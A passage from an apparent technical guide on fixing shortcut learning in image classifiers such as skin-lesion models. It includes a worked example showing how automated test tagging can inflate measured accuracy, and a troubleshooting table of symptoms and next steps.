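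Free training feedback doesn't reduce this expense, because the standard error depends only on the number of test images. Using the same model to tag the test images would save some work, but it could hide the classifier's remaining failures. Suppose the test set has 100 malignant lesions with bandages, 70 of them coloured and 30 transparent, and the model that supplied the masks can't detect the transparent ones. Retraining then corrects the classifier only for coloured bandages, so it classifies 85% of those lesions correctly but only 30% of the lesions with transparent bandages. Its accuracy on all 100 lesions is 68.5%. If the same model tags the test set, it puts the lesions with transparent bandages in the group without bandages, and the developer measures 85% accuracy on the bandaged group.

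### From symptoms to next steps

Correcting one shortcut can make a model depend more on others, as Li and colleagues found in a study cited by *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models. The same may have happened with the ISIC19 images, where dark corners appeared in the explanation maps after Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches. The adding and removing test won't reveal a new shortcut, because it changes only the old one. So someone has to look at fresh explanation maps after each repair, especially for images the classifier gets wrong.

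| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The map improves but the worst group doesn't | The loss flattened gradients only at the training images, or the network never learned the proper evidence | Add and remove the shortcut. If predictions change, train on altered copies. If they don't, collect more images of the rare group |
| Random masks work as well as real ones | Regularisation, or inaccurate real masks | Audit the masks. If they are accurate, stop buying them for this loss |
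| Overall accuracy falls, but only where the shortcut used to give the right answer | The classifier has lost a cue that worked in the test images | Judge the repair by worst-group accuracy, and check that the loss is acceptable in use |
| Accuracy falls in every group | The guidance weight is too high, or the masks cover useful evidence | Lower the weight, then check the masks for overlap with the object |
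| One class improves and the other gets worse | The decision threshold has moved, or mask errors are concentrated in one class | Compare with the original classifier at a matching threshold, and audit each class separately |
| Predictions ignore the old shortcut, but the worst group is still poor and maps highlight something new | A second shortcut has taken over | Tag the new feature, run the adding and removing test on it, and correct both shortcuts together |
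| The result changes from one training run to the next | Too few runs, or too few images in the worst group | Average several runs, and enlarge the test group before buying more feedback |
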